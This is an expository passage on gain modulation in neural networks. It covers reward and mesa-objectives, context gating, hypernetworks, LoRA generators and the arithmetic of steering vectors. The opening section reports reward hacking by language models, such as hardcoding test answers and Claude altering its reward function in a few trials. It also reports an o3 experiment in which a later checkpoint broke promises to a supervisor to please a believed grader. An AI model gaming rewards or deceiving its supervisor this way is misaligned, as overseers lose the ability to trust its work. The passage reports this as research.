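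### Does a trained network contain an objective?

If trained networks don't contain explicit objectives, then something like a pattern of gains may be all that carries their values. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network during training but does not become its goal by default. A simple learning rule of the type Turner had in mind is

Δθ = η·R·∇log π(a),

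where θ stands for the network's weights, η is the learning rate, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it just took. The last term, ∇log π(a), is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more likely. Reward only scales the change, so it modulates learning much as dopamine does in the models of the brain, and it plays no part when the finished network computes its next action.

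Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Computations about the button are strengthened only if they also contributed to the action. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but few people make that their aim.

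Turner restated the position in a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, after language models had begun to cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code. Turner regards this as meeting a specification in an unintended way, rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner concedes a mistake. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Others reject the general claim, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target.

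A network could also acquire an objective that differs from the reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a network that searches through possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it, which they call a mesa-objective. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective might be "reach a door" or "reach something red". Both earn full reward in these mazes, but only "reach a door" would still do so if the doors were blue.

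The blue doors would show what the agent pursues but not how it stores this, because an agent with no search and a very strong response to red would make the same mistake. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a mesa-objective from a behavioural objective, which is whatever a system appears to optimise when judged by its actions. By this definition even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The system with doubled gain on honesty has a behavioural objective in which honesty counts double, but we would have to examine its internal mechanism to tell whether it also has a mesa-objective.

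In 2019 this was speculation, because no one knew what would make ordinary training produce such a search. Evidence has since come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a network with no built-in planner had learned to form plans, and that changing these plans changed its moves.

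Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, removes stretches that hit obstacles, and lets strongly active paths suppress weaker ones. So a network can learn the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues described, at least for a puzzle. It is harder to say whether the objective is explicit, because the same activations represent the plan and determine which plan is chosen.

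Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the weights that extend the paths by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after this change it could hold longer plans and solved a 40 by 40 level. The selective gain made the network more capable without changing its goal.

In language models, the clearest evidence concerns goals given in the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model a list of two to four steps to program. They found the next step encoded in a small share of the model's attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each collect information from earlier tokens. When they made 250 of these heads read the list from a different prompt, the model wrote the next step of that other list about 94% of the time. The model seems to reread the list as it writes, compare it with the code so far and select what remains,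 rather than carry the goal along.

An attention head multiplies the information it takes from each token by a weight, so this selection resembles selective gain on the items of a written objective. When Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted only the part of the heads' computation that determines these weights, the model moved to the predicted step 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads. So the explicit objective and the modulation work together here, although a list of programming steps is far from a lasting value.

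Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found behaviour that an explicit goal does not fully explain. They told a language model to reach a goal square in a grid. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Either an excessive response to keys or a second, weaker goal of collecting them would explain this.

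An experiment on OpenAI's model o3 points towards something more like an internal objective. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finished tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

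The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. A fixed gain on honesty would have produced similar rates whichever reward the documents described. The late version behaved more as if it had the objective "do what the grader rewards" and relied on its beliefs about what that was, although such beliefs could also work by changing the gain on honesty.

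The second copy usually abandoned the task to do what it believed the grader wanted, which comes close to the reward-seeking that Turner thought unlikely. The experiment did not test whether the model would tamper with the reward signal. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

### A gain that serves an objective

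Something also has to set the gains, and that may itself be an explicit objective. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, studied this case. Their simplest model is a single neuron that multiplies its input x by a weight w and a gain factor to produce the output x·w·(1 + g). The neuron has to tell two overlapping groups of inputs apart. The weight learns from errors in the usual way, while a separate procedure chooses the gain signal g at every moment of training so as to maximise

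V = ∫ γ^t·[k·P(t) − C(g(t))] dt.

Here P is the neuron's performance, k converts performance into reward, C is a cost that grows with the square of the gain signal, and γ is the discount factor. The integral adds up the net reward over all of training. The procedure simulates a complete training run, calculates how a small change in g at each moment would affect V, adjusts g accordingly, and repeats.

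The best strategy was to use high gain early and reduce it later. High gain at the start lowered immediate reward but made the neuron learn faster. The procedure used more gain when future reward counted for more, and less when the inputs were noisier, because gain could not remove the noise.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues then gave every weight in a two-layer network its own gain. When the network was trained to recognise handwritten digits, the gains were largest early in training and around the periods of fastest improvement. When two tasks alternated every 1,800 steps, the gains began to change shortly before each switch, which reduced the jump in errors. The procedure could prepare for the switches because its simulated training run included all of them, not because the network had learned to foresee them.

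Most of these results come from linear networks, whose units never saturate, so uniform gain could not reverse a preference in them as it did in the tanh example. The gains here were selective, but they did not determine what counted as success. If P measured something else, the same procedure would find different gains. V remains outside the network, in a role like the one Byrnes gives to the brain's innate circuits. Someone who inspected only the weights and gains would not find V there.

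## How is modulation built into artificial networks?

To choose gains, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues had to simulate a whole training run in advance, which is rarely practical. Most other designs get their modulating signal from a second network, or from a label that identifies the current task. They differ mainly in what the signal controls. It can switch units on and off, change the slopes of their responses, scale groups of connections, or supply all the weights of another network.

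### Units that switch on and off

A network that learns several tasks one after another usually forgets the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), this happens because training on a new task changes the weights that earlier tasks depended on. Training on all the tasks together avoids the problem, but requires the data for the earlier tasks.

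Another way to protect task A is to give the two tasks different units. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, gave each unit in a network's middle layers the output

h_i = m_i·f(Σ_j w_ij·x_j + b_i),

where f is the response function and m_i is a gate, equal to 1 if the unit is on for the current task and 0 if it is off. For each task they picked 80% of the units at random and turned them off, both while the network learned the task and whenever it performed the task later. This is selective gain with only two settings.

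Training changes a connection only if the units at both ends are on. With 20% of units on in each of two neighbouring layers, a task uses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the connections between them. A second task with its own random pattern changes only about 4% of the connections that the first task uses, but nine tasks after the first together change about 31% of them, and 99 tasks change about 98%.

The results follow this arithmetic fairly closely. Masse and colleagues made each task by scrambling the 784 pixels of handwritten digit images, using the same scramble for every image in a task. Their network reached 98.5% accuracy on any single task, but after learning 100 tasks in a row it averaged 19.1% across all of them, where guessing would give 10%. With gating, the average was 97.1% after ten tasks and fell to 61.4% after 100.

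Gating worked much better alongside a method that protects important weights. Methods of this kind add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + c·Σ_i Ω_i·(w_i − w_i*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, w_i* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, Ω_i is an estimate of how much those tasks depend on it, and c sets the strength of the protection. Elastic weight consolidation estimates Ω_i after each task, from how much a small change in the weight affects the output. Synaptic intelligence estimates it during training, from how the weight's changes line up with the gradient of the loss.

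The table gives average accuracy after 100 tasks, with synaptic intelligence protecting the weights. Each photograph task had ten new kinds of object, and the same ten output units had to stand for different objects each time. A network that only had to learn the latest of these tasks averaged 56.5%.

| Method | Scrambled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
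| Weight protection alone | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Weight protection and a task label as input | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Weight protection, a label and five separate subnetworks | 93.1% | 40.0% |
| Weight protection and gating | 95.4% | 50.7% |

Part of the benefit of gating comes from telling the network which task it is doing. With the photographs, a task label raised accuracy from 12.3% to 42.7%, and replacing the label with gates added only another eight points. The gates mattered more over longer sequences. After 500 scrambles, the network with both gates and protection averaged 90.7%, compared with 54.9% with protection alone.

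The two methods complement each other because protection makes a network rigid. As tasks accumulate, more weights become important to some earlier task, so fewer remain free to change. Gating keeps more weights free. In the first layer, it reduced the average importance of a weight from 0.79 to 0.22. When the gated network learned its hundredth task, the weights between its middle layers moved almost seven times as far as they did without gates, but most of this movement was in weights that mattered little to earlier tasks.

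Masse and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks from neuroscience experiments. Some of these tasks contradict each other. For example, the network must look in the direction a pattern of dots moves in one task and in the opposite direction in another. With weight protection and a task label, average accuracy was 80.0% and accuracy on the worst task was 43.1%. With weight protection and gating, these figures were 98.2% and 92.9%.

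A later review, *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), also reports that gating works poorly alone but very well with weight protection. Gating alone can be enough when there are few tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* describes a network with gates set by hand so that each unit was active in only one of two tasks. With these gates, the network no longer forgot the first task after learning the second. But if each task needs a fifth of the units, at most five tasks can have separate sets.

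All these gates depend on a correct label. With the wrong one, the network would switch on the wrong units, and intact weights would not help. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that many gating methods assume the context is always clear, and that inferring it has proved difficult. Some newer models try to do without the label. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes a network whose own activity sets the gates while it retrieves a memory. *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* describes a model of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The model infers the context from current inputs and multiplies the gain of a whole frontal network, which reduces forgetting.

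### Slopes that a second network sets

A gate has two settings, but a gain can take any value. Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, used a second network to set the slope and offset of every unit in a main network. The response of a unit to its summed input x is

σ(zᵀ(x·w_s + w_b)),

where z is a short list of numbers from the second network. Every unit receives the same z, but each has its own w_s and w_b, which training sets. The slope is zᵀw_s and the offset is zᵀw_b. This closely resembles the receptor equation for the brain, in which one broadcast level m produced different gains in cells with different sensitivities.

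The gains in this design can also be negative. Suppose z is a single number and a unit has w_s = 2 and w_b = 0. An input of 0.4 gives 0.8 when z = 1, 0 when z = 0, and −0.8 when z = −1. Unlike the positive gains in the previous section's model of choice, this signal can reverse a unit's response to the same input. Vecoven and colleagues found units in their trained networks whose slopes changed sign from one task to another.

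They tested the design on agents that had to work out a new task from experience. The main network received only the current observation, while the second network received the history of observations, actions and rewards, so anything the agent had learned about the current task could reach the main network only through z.

In the simplest task, the agent had to hit a target whose apparent position was off by a hidden amount. It earned 10 points for landing within one unit of the target, and otherwise lost points equal to its distance from the target. After 20,000 training episodes, the agents earned an average of 4,534 points per episode, about 97% of the 4,679 that an optimal player would expect. At the start of an episode, z was nearly the same whatever the hidden offset. As the agent gathered evidence, z settled at a value that depended on the offset.

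On average, the modulated networks learned faster than ordinary recurrent networks of nearly the same size, and their results varied less across 15 training runs. The advantage depended partly on the design of the comparison network, since an ordinary recurrent network without extra hidden layers did just as well on the simplest task.

In another task, one of two targets was worth 100 points and the other cost 50, and the agent had to find out which was which. Vecoven and colleagues interfered with z during a single episode:

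1. They held z at its starting value, and the agent explored.
2. They released z, and the agent learned to go to the good target.
3. They held z at its new value, and the agent kept going to the good target, although it became slightly worse at avoiding the bad one.
4. They swapped the two targets while still holding z, and the agent now always went to the bad target.
5. They released z again, and the agent switched to the good target.

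The weights stayed the same throughout, so the value of z determined which target the agent favoured. This is close to a preference carried by gain alone. The preference lasted as long as the experimenters held the signal fixed, even when it had become harmful, and disappeared soon after they let the signal respond to rewards again.

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced for answering questions about pictures, uses almost the same arithmetic. One network processes the picture and a second reads the question. For each feature c that the picture network computes, the second network supplies a scale γ_c and a shift β_c:

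F_c′ = γ_c·F_c + β_c.

In the design by Vecoven and colleagues, zᵀw_s serves as γ_c and zᵀw_b as β_c. Together, the scale and shift can set a threshold. Suppose a feature for redness has strength 0.5 at a red cube and 0.1 at a brown one. With γ = 3 and β = −1, these become 0.5 and −0.7. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, the feature stays active only at the red cube. A question about red objects could produce these settings, while a question about shapes could leave colour features at low gain.

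A network also has far fewer slopes to control than weights. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them but only 1,000 slopes on the receiving side. Vecoven and colleagues give this as a reason to expect their design to extend more easily to very large networks than one that controls every weight.

### Groups of connections that grow and shrink together

Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, found a cheap way to control connections as well. They built a large recurrent network whose weight matrix is the sum of a few simple components, and let a small recurrent network scale each component:

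W(t) = Σ_k s_k(t)·ℓ_k·r_kᵀ, with s(t) = σ(A·z(t) + b).

Here z(t) is the activity of the small network, A and b are fixed after training, and σ is the logistic curve, which keeps each s_k between 0 and 1. The vector r_k measures how strongly a pattern is present in the large network's activity, and ℓ_k is the pattern that the network feeds back in response. The matrix is low-rank because a few patterns generate all its entries. In one experiment, a small network of 5 units controlled the 10,000 connections among 100 units through three numbers.

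The activity x of the large network changes according to

τ·dx/dt = −x + W(t)·tanh(x) + B·u(t),

where u is the input, B the input weights, and τ a time constant that sets how fast activity fades. To see what the scaling does, Costacurta and colleagues simplified the equation. They replaced tanh(x) with x, left out the input, and assumed that each component feeds back the same pattern that it detects (ℓ_k = r_k) and that the patterns don't overlap. The strength w_k of pattern k then follows

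τ·dw_k/dt = −(1 − s_k)·w_k.

The scaling signal s_k sets how long the network holds a pattern. If s_k = 0, nothing sustains the pattern, and it falls to 37% of its initial strength after a time τ. If s_k = 0.9, it is still at 90% after the same time, and if s_k = 1, it stays indefinitely.

This is also what the forget gate does in a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a standard design for processing sequences since 1997. Costacurta and colleagues put the input back and advanced time in single steps with τ = 1, which gives the first of these equations. The second is the rule for an LSTM's memory:

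w(t) = s(t)·w(t−1) + input

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·c̃(t)

In an LSTM, c is the stored memory, c̃ the new candidate content, f the forget gate and i the input gate. The scaling signal s occupies the same place as f. The input gate matches less closely, because the simplified network adds its input unscaled, as if i were always 1. Costacurta and colleagues also proved that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the behaviour of their network. Engineers had therefore been using a form of gain modulation for decades, although they described it as memory control.

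A memory test supports the comparison. Each network received a position, such as 10, followed by 25 random whole numbers, and had to report the number at that position. The modulated networks and the LSTMs learned the task, while recurrent networks without gates largely failed. In one of the successful networks, some scaling signals switched between 0 and 1 at times that depended on the requested position. For this task, the large network also had to send signals back to the small one.

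The design also helped networks generalize to new time intervals. Costacurta and colleagues trained networks to measure an interval and reproduce it as a steadily rising output. Ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and modulated networks all learned the four training intervals, but the modulated networks made smaller errors on intervals that were shorter or longer than these. When the researchers held one of the three scaling signals near its starting value, the network could no longer adjust the slope of its output to the interval.

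In a last experiment, networks learned to report a visible angle, to report the opposite of a visible angle, and to report an angle from memory. The researchers then froze the large network and retrained only the small one to report the opposite angle from memory. The modulated network did about as well as LSTMs and ordinary recurrent networks with retrained input weights, and considerably better than a low-rank network without modulation. Rescaling was enough because the new task combined abilities the network already had. None of the networks had many more than 100 units, far fewer than a modern language model.

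### Networks that write the weights of other networks

David Ha and colleagues introduced hypernetworks in 2016. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network, so it can in principle change everything about how the other network responds. In one version, which Costacurta and colleagues describe, the hypernetwork builds a recurrent network's weights as a mixture of learned matrices,

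W = Σ_k s_k·M_k.

This has the same form as the low-rank design, but each M_k can be any matrix. Ha and colleagues simplified it so that the hypernetwork only scaled the rows of one learned matrix. Each row holds the weights of all connections into one unit, so scaling it multiplies that unit's summed input, as Wybo and colleagues' gains did. The simplified hypernetwork therefore set a selective gain for each unit.

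Hypernetworks offer another way to prevent forgetting. Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, gave the hypernetwork a short list of numbers, e_t, to identify each task t. From this it generates all the weights of the main network. When a new task T arrives, training minimises

L = L_new + c·Σ_{t<T} ‖h(e_t, φ) − h(e_t, φ*)‖²,

where h(e_t, φ) are the weights that the hypernetwork generates for task t, φ are the hypernetwork's own weights, and φ* is a copy of them from before the new task. The penalty is zero as long as the hypernetwork still generates the old weights for the old tasks.

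A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the main network has one weight w, which the hypernetwork computes as w = φ_1·e_1 + φ_2·e_2. The first task has the label (1, 0) and needs w = 2, so training sets φ_1 = 2 and leaves φ_2 at 0. The second task has the label (0.6, 0.8) and needs w = −1. Training can now set φ_2 = −2.75 and leave φ_1 unchanged. The weight for the second task is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2.75 = −1, while the weight for the first is still 2. An ordinary network that had to use the same weight for both tasks could get only one of them right.

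The weight protection that Masse and colleagues used restricts changes to the working network's own weights. With a hypernetwork, φ can change a lot as long as the hypernetwork's outputs for old tasks stay the same. Training needs the labels of the old tasks and one copy of φ, but none of the old data. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best earlier results on standard tests of sequential learning and retained earlier tasks over long sequences.

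Generating every weight at once would need a very large hypernetwork. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes running the hypernetwork many times, each time with an extra input that identifies one chunk of the main network. These extra inputs are the same for all tasks, so the tasks share some structure.

The main network still needs the right label when it performs a task. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023) describes alternatives that work out the task from a single test example and generate weights for that example.

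### Hypernetworks for language models

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for a hypernetwork to generate from scratch. Recent hypernetworks generate an adapter instead, which is a small addition to weights that otherwise stay fixed. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It changes the output of a weight matrix W from W·x to

W·x + α·B·A·x,

where A and B are two narrow matrices and α sets the strength of the addition. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. An adapter of rank 8 for that matrix has only 64,000, because A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns.

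Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) generates such adapters from a written description of a task. *LatentSkill* (2026) explains that a single hypernetwork receives a representation of the task and representations identifying the layer and the part of the layer, and generates an adapter for each part in one pass. The user doesn't need to fine-tune the model for each new task.

*In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes how such a hypernetwork learns. The hypernetwork generates an adapter from an instruction, the model answers using that adapter, and a loss function measures the error in the answer. The gradient of the loss passes back through the adapter into the hypernetwork, which learns to generate adapters that improve the answers.

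Much like a broadcast in the brain, the same task description reaches all layers, but each layer has its own identifying numbers, which determine how the description changes that layer. However, a hypernetwork does not by itself make a model responsive to context. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gębala, 2026) used one to generate adapters for all the attention layers of RoBERTa, an older language model, but gave it only the identity of each layer, so after training the adapters are the same for every text. In contrast, the hypernetwork in *MoEGen* (2026) generates a separate adapter for each input by selecting a few short codes from a larger set and decoding them.

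Other systems take different inputs. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into an adapter, so the model can use the document's contents without having them in the prompt. *LatentSkill* does the same with written skills for AI agents, and also controls the agent's behaviour by scaling the adapter. The scale α acts as a gain on everything the adapter adds, since doubling α doubles the term α·B·A·x. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor comments on an agent's work, and a hypernetwork turns the comments into changes to the agent's weights while the agent is in use.

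HyperSteer, another system from 2025, uses a hypernetwork to turn a description of the desired behaviour into a steering vector rather than an adapter.

Like written instructions, these systems make it harder to distinguish an explicit objective from modulation. *vSFT* lists as an advantage that people can store and edit generated adapters as text, and convert the text into weights only when they need it. Someone could write "admit uncertainty" and get an adapter that makes the model do so. The objective would be easy to read in the text, but the model would run on the adapter's thousands of numbers. Whether the adapter matched the text would depend on how well the hypernetwork had learned to translate text into weights.

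Generated adapters also differ from those from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared adapters that Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system, SHINE, generated for different documents. The generated adapters concentrated their effect in fewer directions than fine-tuned adapters did, and these directions were more alike from one document to the next. The fine-tuned adapters were almost at right angles to one another.

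Adapters can distort each other's effects when a model uses several at once. Suppose two adapters each add one unit along their own direction. Their sum adds one unit along each direction if the directions are at right angles, but 1.8 units along each if the overlap between them is 0.8. Yang and colleagues got better results by combining the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before generating a single adapter. The same problem could arise if people used generated adapters to carry several values, but Yang and colleagues tested only knowledge from documents.

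### Adapting while the synapses stay fixed

In the designs so far, the modulating network gets its abilities from training, and most designs use it to select or combine things the main network has already learned. Capone and Falorsi (2026), in *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses*, wanted a network to learn something new through modulation, without changing its connections.

They began with a standard learning rule. A network produces an output y from a set of features z by means of weights w, compares it with a target y*, and adjusts the weights:

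e = y* − y, y = w·z, τ·dw/dt = e·z.

Normally w would be the strengths of synapses, but Capone and Falorsi made it the activity of other units, which they call "virtual weights". One network calculates the output from w and z, and another calculates how w should change. The synapses of both networks stay fixed while w changes.

Both calculations require the network to multiply two of its inputs, w by z and e by z. Ordinary units add up their inputs, so they can only approximate a product. Capone and Falorsi therefore used units with two kinds of input, modelled on cortical neurons that receive sensory signals near the cell body and contextual signals at the far end of a long branch. Leaving out the feedback between units, the response is

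φ((b + γ·a)·(x + β·a)),

where x is the ordinary input, a the contextual input, b a constant, and β and γ set the two effects of context. With γ = 0, context can only add to the input. With γ = 1, it also multiplies it.

They first ran an ordinary learning algorithm on a few tasks and recorded every step. They then trained only the output connections of two otherwise random networks to reproduce those steps. Finally, they fixed all connections and gave the system new tasks.

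In one experiment, the system chose repeatedly among ten options. Five gave a reward 95% of the time and the other five 5% of the time. The even-numbered options were the good ones during preparation, and the odd-numbered options were the good ones during the test. Systems with gain modulation found the good options about as well as the original learning algorithm, often in fewer tries. Systems without it did not reliably settle on the good options, and they needed many more units to reach their best scores.

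A second test required an agent to find a hidden object in a square arena, knowing only its own position and the rewards it received. Capone and Falorsi prepared the system using eight object locations. With gain modulation, it also learned to find objects at new locations. Without gain modulation, it performed acceptably at the original locations but extremely poorly at new ones. Exact multiplication seems to matter most at new locations, because an approximation that fits the recorded steps can be very inaccurate outside their range.

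The method also worked with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers first trained a network to walk in each of four directions, and the gain-modulated system then learned which direction to choose at each position. It reached targets that were not in its training set.

Capone and Falorsi suggest that transformers may adapt to examples in a prompt by a similar process, because attention also multiplies signals together. Other researchers had shown that a simplified attention layer can carry out steps of gradient descent, which makes the idea plausible. However, the experiments with small recurrent networks do not test it.

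The synapses in this system are fixed, but they store a method of learning, which makes the agent's preferences easier to change. The title of their work could therefore give a misleading impression of stability. The preference for odd-numbered options exists only in the virtual weights, which are held in the network's activity. Resetting that activity would erase the preference, and a new pattern of rewards would replace it.

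### Several modulators at once

The systems above mostly use one modulating network for one purpose. Mei and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what makes the brain adaptable. Engineers often follow Doya and match each neuromodulator to one setting of a learning algorithm. Mei and colleagues think this may be too simple, because neuromodulators affect one another and act on different parts of the brain over different periods.

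They illustrate the alternative with a network for a task in which the agent must respond to some stimuli and withhold a response to others. The stimulus that calls for a response changes without warning. One part of the network chooses the action. Another estimates the expected reward, and its prediction error changes the connections, as dopamine does. A third part predicts what should happen next. When its prediction fails, it releases a signal like noradrenaline, which makes the other two parts easier to change and encourages the agent to try other actions.

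Mei and colleagues measure this exploration by entropy,

H = −Σ_a p(a)·log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a. An agent that responds and holds back equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, one that makes the same choice 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that always makes the same choice has 0. After a change in the task, the noradrenaline signal should raise the entropy for a while, so that the agent discovers the new rule sooner. They propose to check this by switching the signal off. They also acknowledge that noise could make the predicting part unreliable, and that several interacting groups of neurons are hard to train even for a simple task.

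Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, make a broader proposal. They want artificial versions of many chemicals, which would adjust learning rates, protect some weights, direct the flow of information and decide how much each task matters. For the last of these they suggest a loss of the form

L = Σ_T f(s_T, T)·L_T,

where L_T is the loss on task T and f(s_T, T) is a factor that a global signal sets. If the factor for one task rises from 1 to 3, errors on that task affect the weights three times as much. The modulator would then change an explicit objective, in the same way that selective gain reweighted the considerations in the model of honesty and helpfulness.

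One of Li and colleagues' suggestions is to imitate oxytocin, a hormone that affects trust and social behaviour, by giving groups of learning agents extra reward for cooperation. This comes close to values in the ordinary sense, but the preference for cooperation would come from a reward that the designers wrote, as in any other system trained by reward.

Engineers have already built some of the simpler forms of modulation. *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues, 2018) used simulated evolution to find signals that adjust a learning algorithm's settings separately for each layer during training. The evolved signals differed between layers, changed over time, and also worked on networks and problems that were not used in the evolution. This makes modulation of learning look practical, but it doesn't show whether many interacting signals would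 work better than a few.

### What the tests measured

The experiments on forgetting tested a skill, the network's ability to perform an old task when given that task's label. A value would show in what the network chose when it could act in several ways and no label specified which. A network could sort the first set of digits perfectly after 500 tasks, and we would still not know what it would favour when given such a choice.

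The agents in the studies by Vecoven and colleagues and by Capone and Falorsi did have choices, but the tests rewarded them for quickly giving up a preference once it stopped earning reward. A system meant to keep a value would sometimes have to hold on to a preference after that point. The penalty that von Oswald and colleagues used could protect the weights behind a value as well as those behind a skill, but they tested it only on skills.

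## What does a steering vector change inside a language model?

A steering vector lets someone add a modulating signal to a language model from outside, for example to make its text more cheerful, simpler or more truthful. Most language models have no second network that sends them such signals.

### Building the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used a common recipe to control summaries of articles and conversations:

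1. Write pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property. They used 100 pairs for each property, for example positive and negative sentiment.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token.
3. Average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other.
4. While the model writes, add a multiple of this difference to the stream at the same layer.

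In symbols,

s = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻) and x′ = x + λ·s,

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the recorded activations, s is the steering vector and λ its strength. If the cheerful texts average (2, 5, 1) and the gloomy ones (2, 1, 3), then s = (0, 4, −2). The first entry cancels because both sides share it. Any other difference stays in, so if the cheerful texts also contain more exclamation marks, the vector will partly encode exclamation marks.

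*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to find a vector. Some methods train it to make desired outputs more likely, while others first sort the activations into features without labels. Training can make a large difference. In *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an unsteered model scored 50% on a personality test. A vector made by subtracting averages raised the score to 53%, while trained vectors raised it to between 97% and 99%.

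### A constant that acts partly as gain

A layer multiplies its input h by weights W and adds a constant b, called the bias. With a steering vector v at strength m, the output becomes

W·h + b + m·v = W·h + (b + m·v).

As Xu and colleagues point out, steering is the same as changing the bias. Someone could add the steering vector v, scaled by m, to the bias b, store the sum b + m·v in the model, and get the same behaviour permanently. The vector changes no slopes at the point of addition, so it isn't gain modulation there.

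It becomes partly gain at the next step. Transformers normalise the stream before a block uses it, which means rescaling it to a standard size. One common version, leaving out some learned factors, is

norm(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_n²)/n).

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 0, 5).

| Activation | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (1.04, 1.39, 0) |
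| (3, 4, 5) | 7.07 | (0.73, 0.98, 1.22) |

Adding the steering vector (0, 0, 5) to the activation (3, 4, 0) leaves the first two entries unchanged, but normalisation then reduces them to 71% of the size they would have had without the vector. Their ratio is still 3 to 4, so the gain is uniform on everything except the added direction. If the activation has length r and the vector has length q at right angles to it, the factor is r/√(r² + q²). A vector can also increase gain. Adding (−3, 0, 0) instead shortens the activation to (0, 4, 0), and normalisation then makes the second entry 25% larger than it would have been without the vector.

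Gated units provide a second route. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each unit multiplies two signals:

output_i = φ(gate_i)·content_i,

where both signals are weighted sums of the block's input and φ is a response function. Say φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and a unit's gate is 0.5. If the steering vector adds 1 to the gate and nothing to the content, the unit responds three times as strongly to its content. Another unit, whose gate weights are at right angles to the vector, responds as before. The same vector reaches both, and their own weights determine the gain, much as receptors do in the brain.

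Other methods multiply activations directly. IA³, for example, learns a factor for each entry of certain activations. Multiplying (3, 4, 0) by (2, 1, 5) gives (6, 4, 0), which makes the first entry larger than the second but leaves the third at 0. The steering vector puts a 5 there whether or not the text contains what that entry represents. Steering can therefore supply a missing signal, which pure gain cannot do, but it can also make a model respond to something that isn't in the text.

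### Angle and length

Since steering changes both the direction of an activation and its length, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, controlled the two separately. They replaced an activation of length r with

y = k·r·(t·s + √(1 − t²)·u),

where s is the steering direction, u is the direction of everything in the activation at right angles to s, t sets how closely the result points along s, and k multiplies the length. In the example above, plain addition corresponds to t = 0.71 and k = 1.41. Keeping the same angle but restoring the old length, with k = 1, gives (2.12, 2.83, 3.54).

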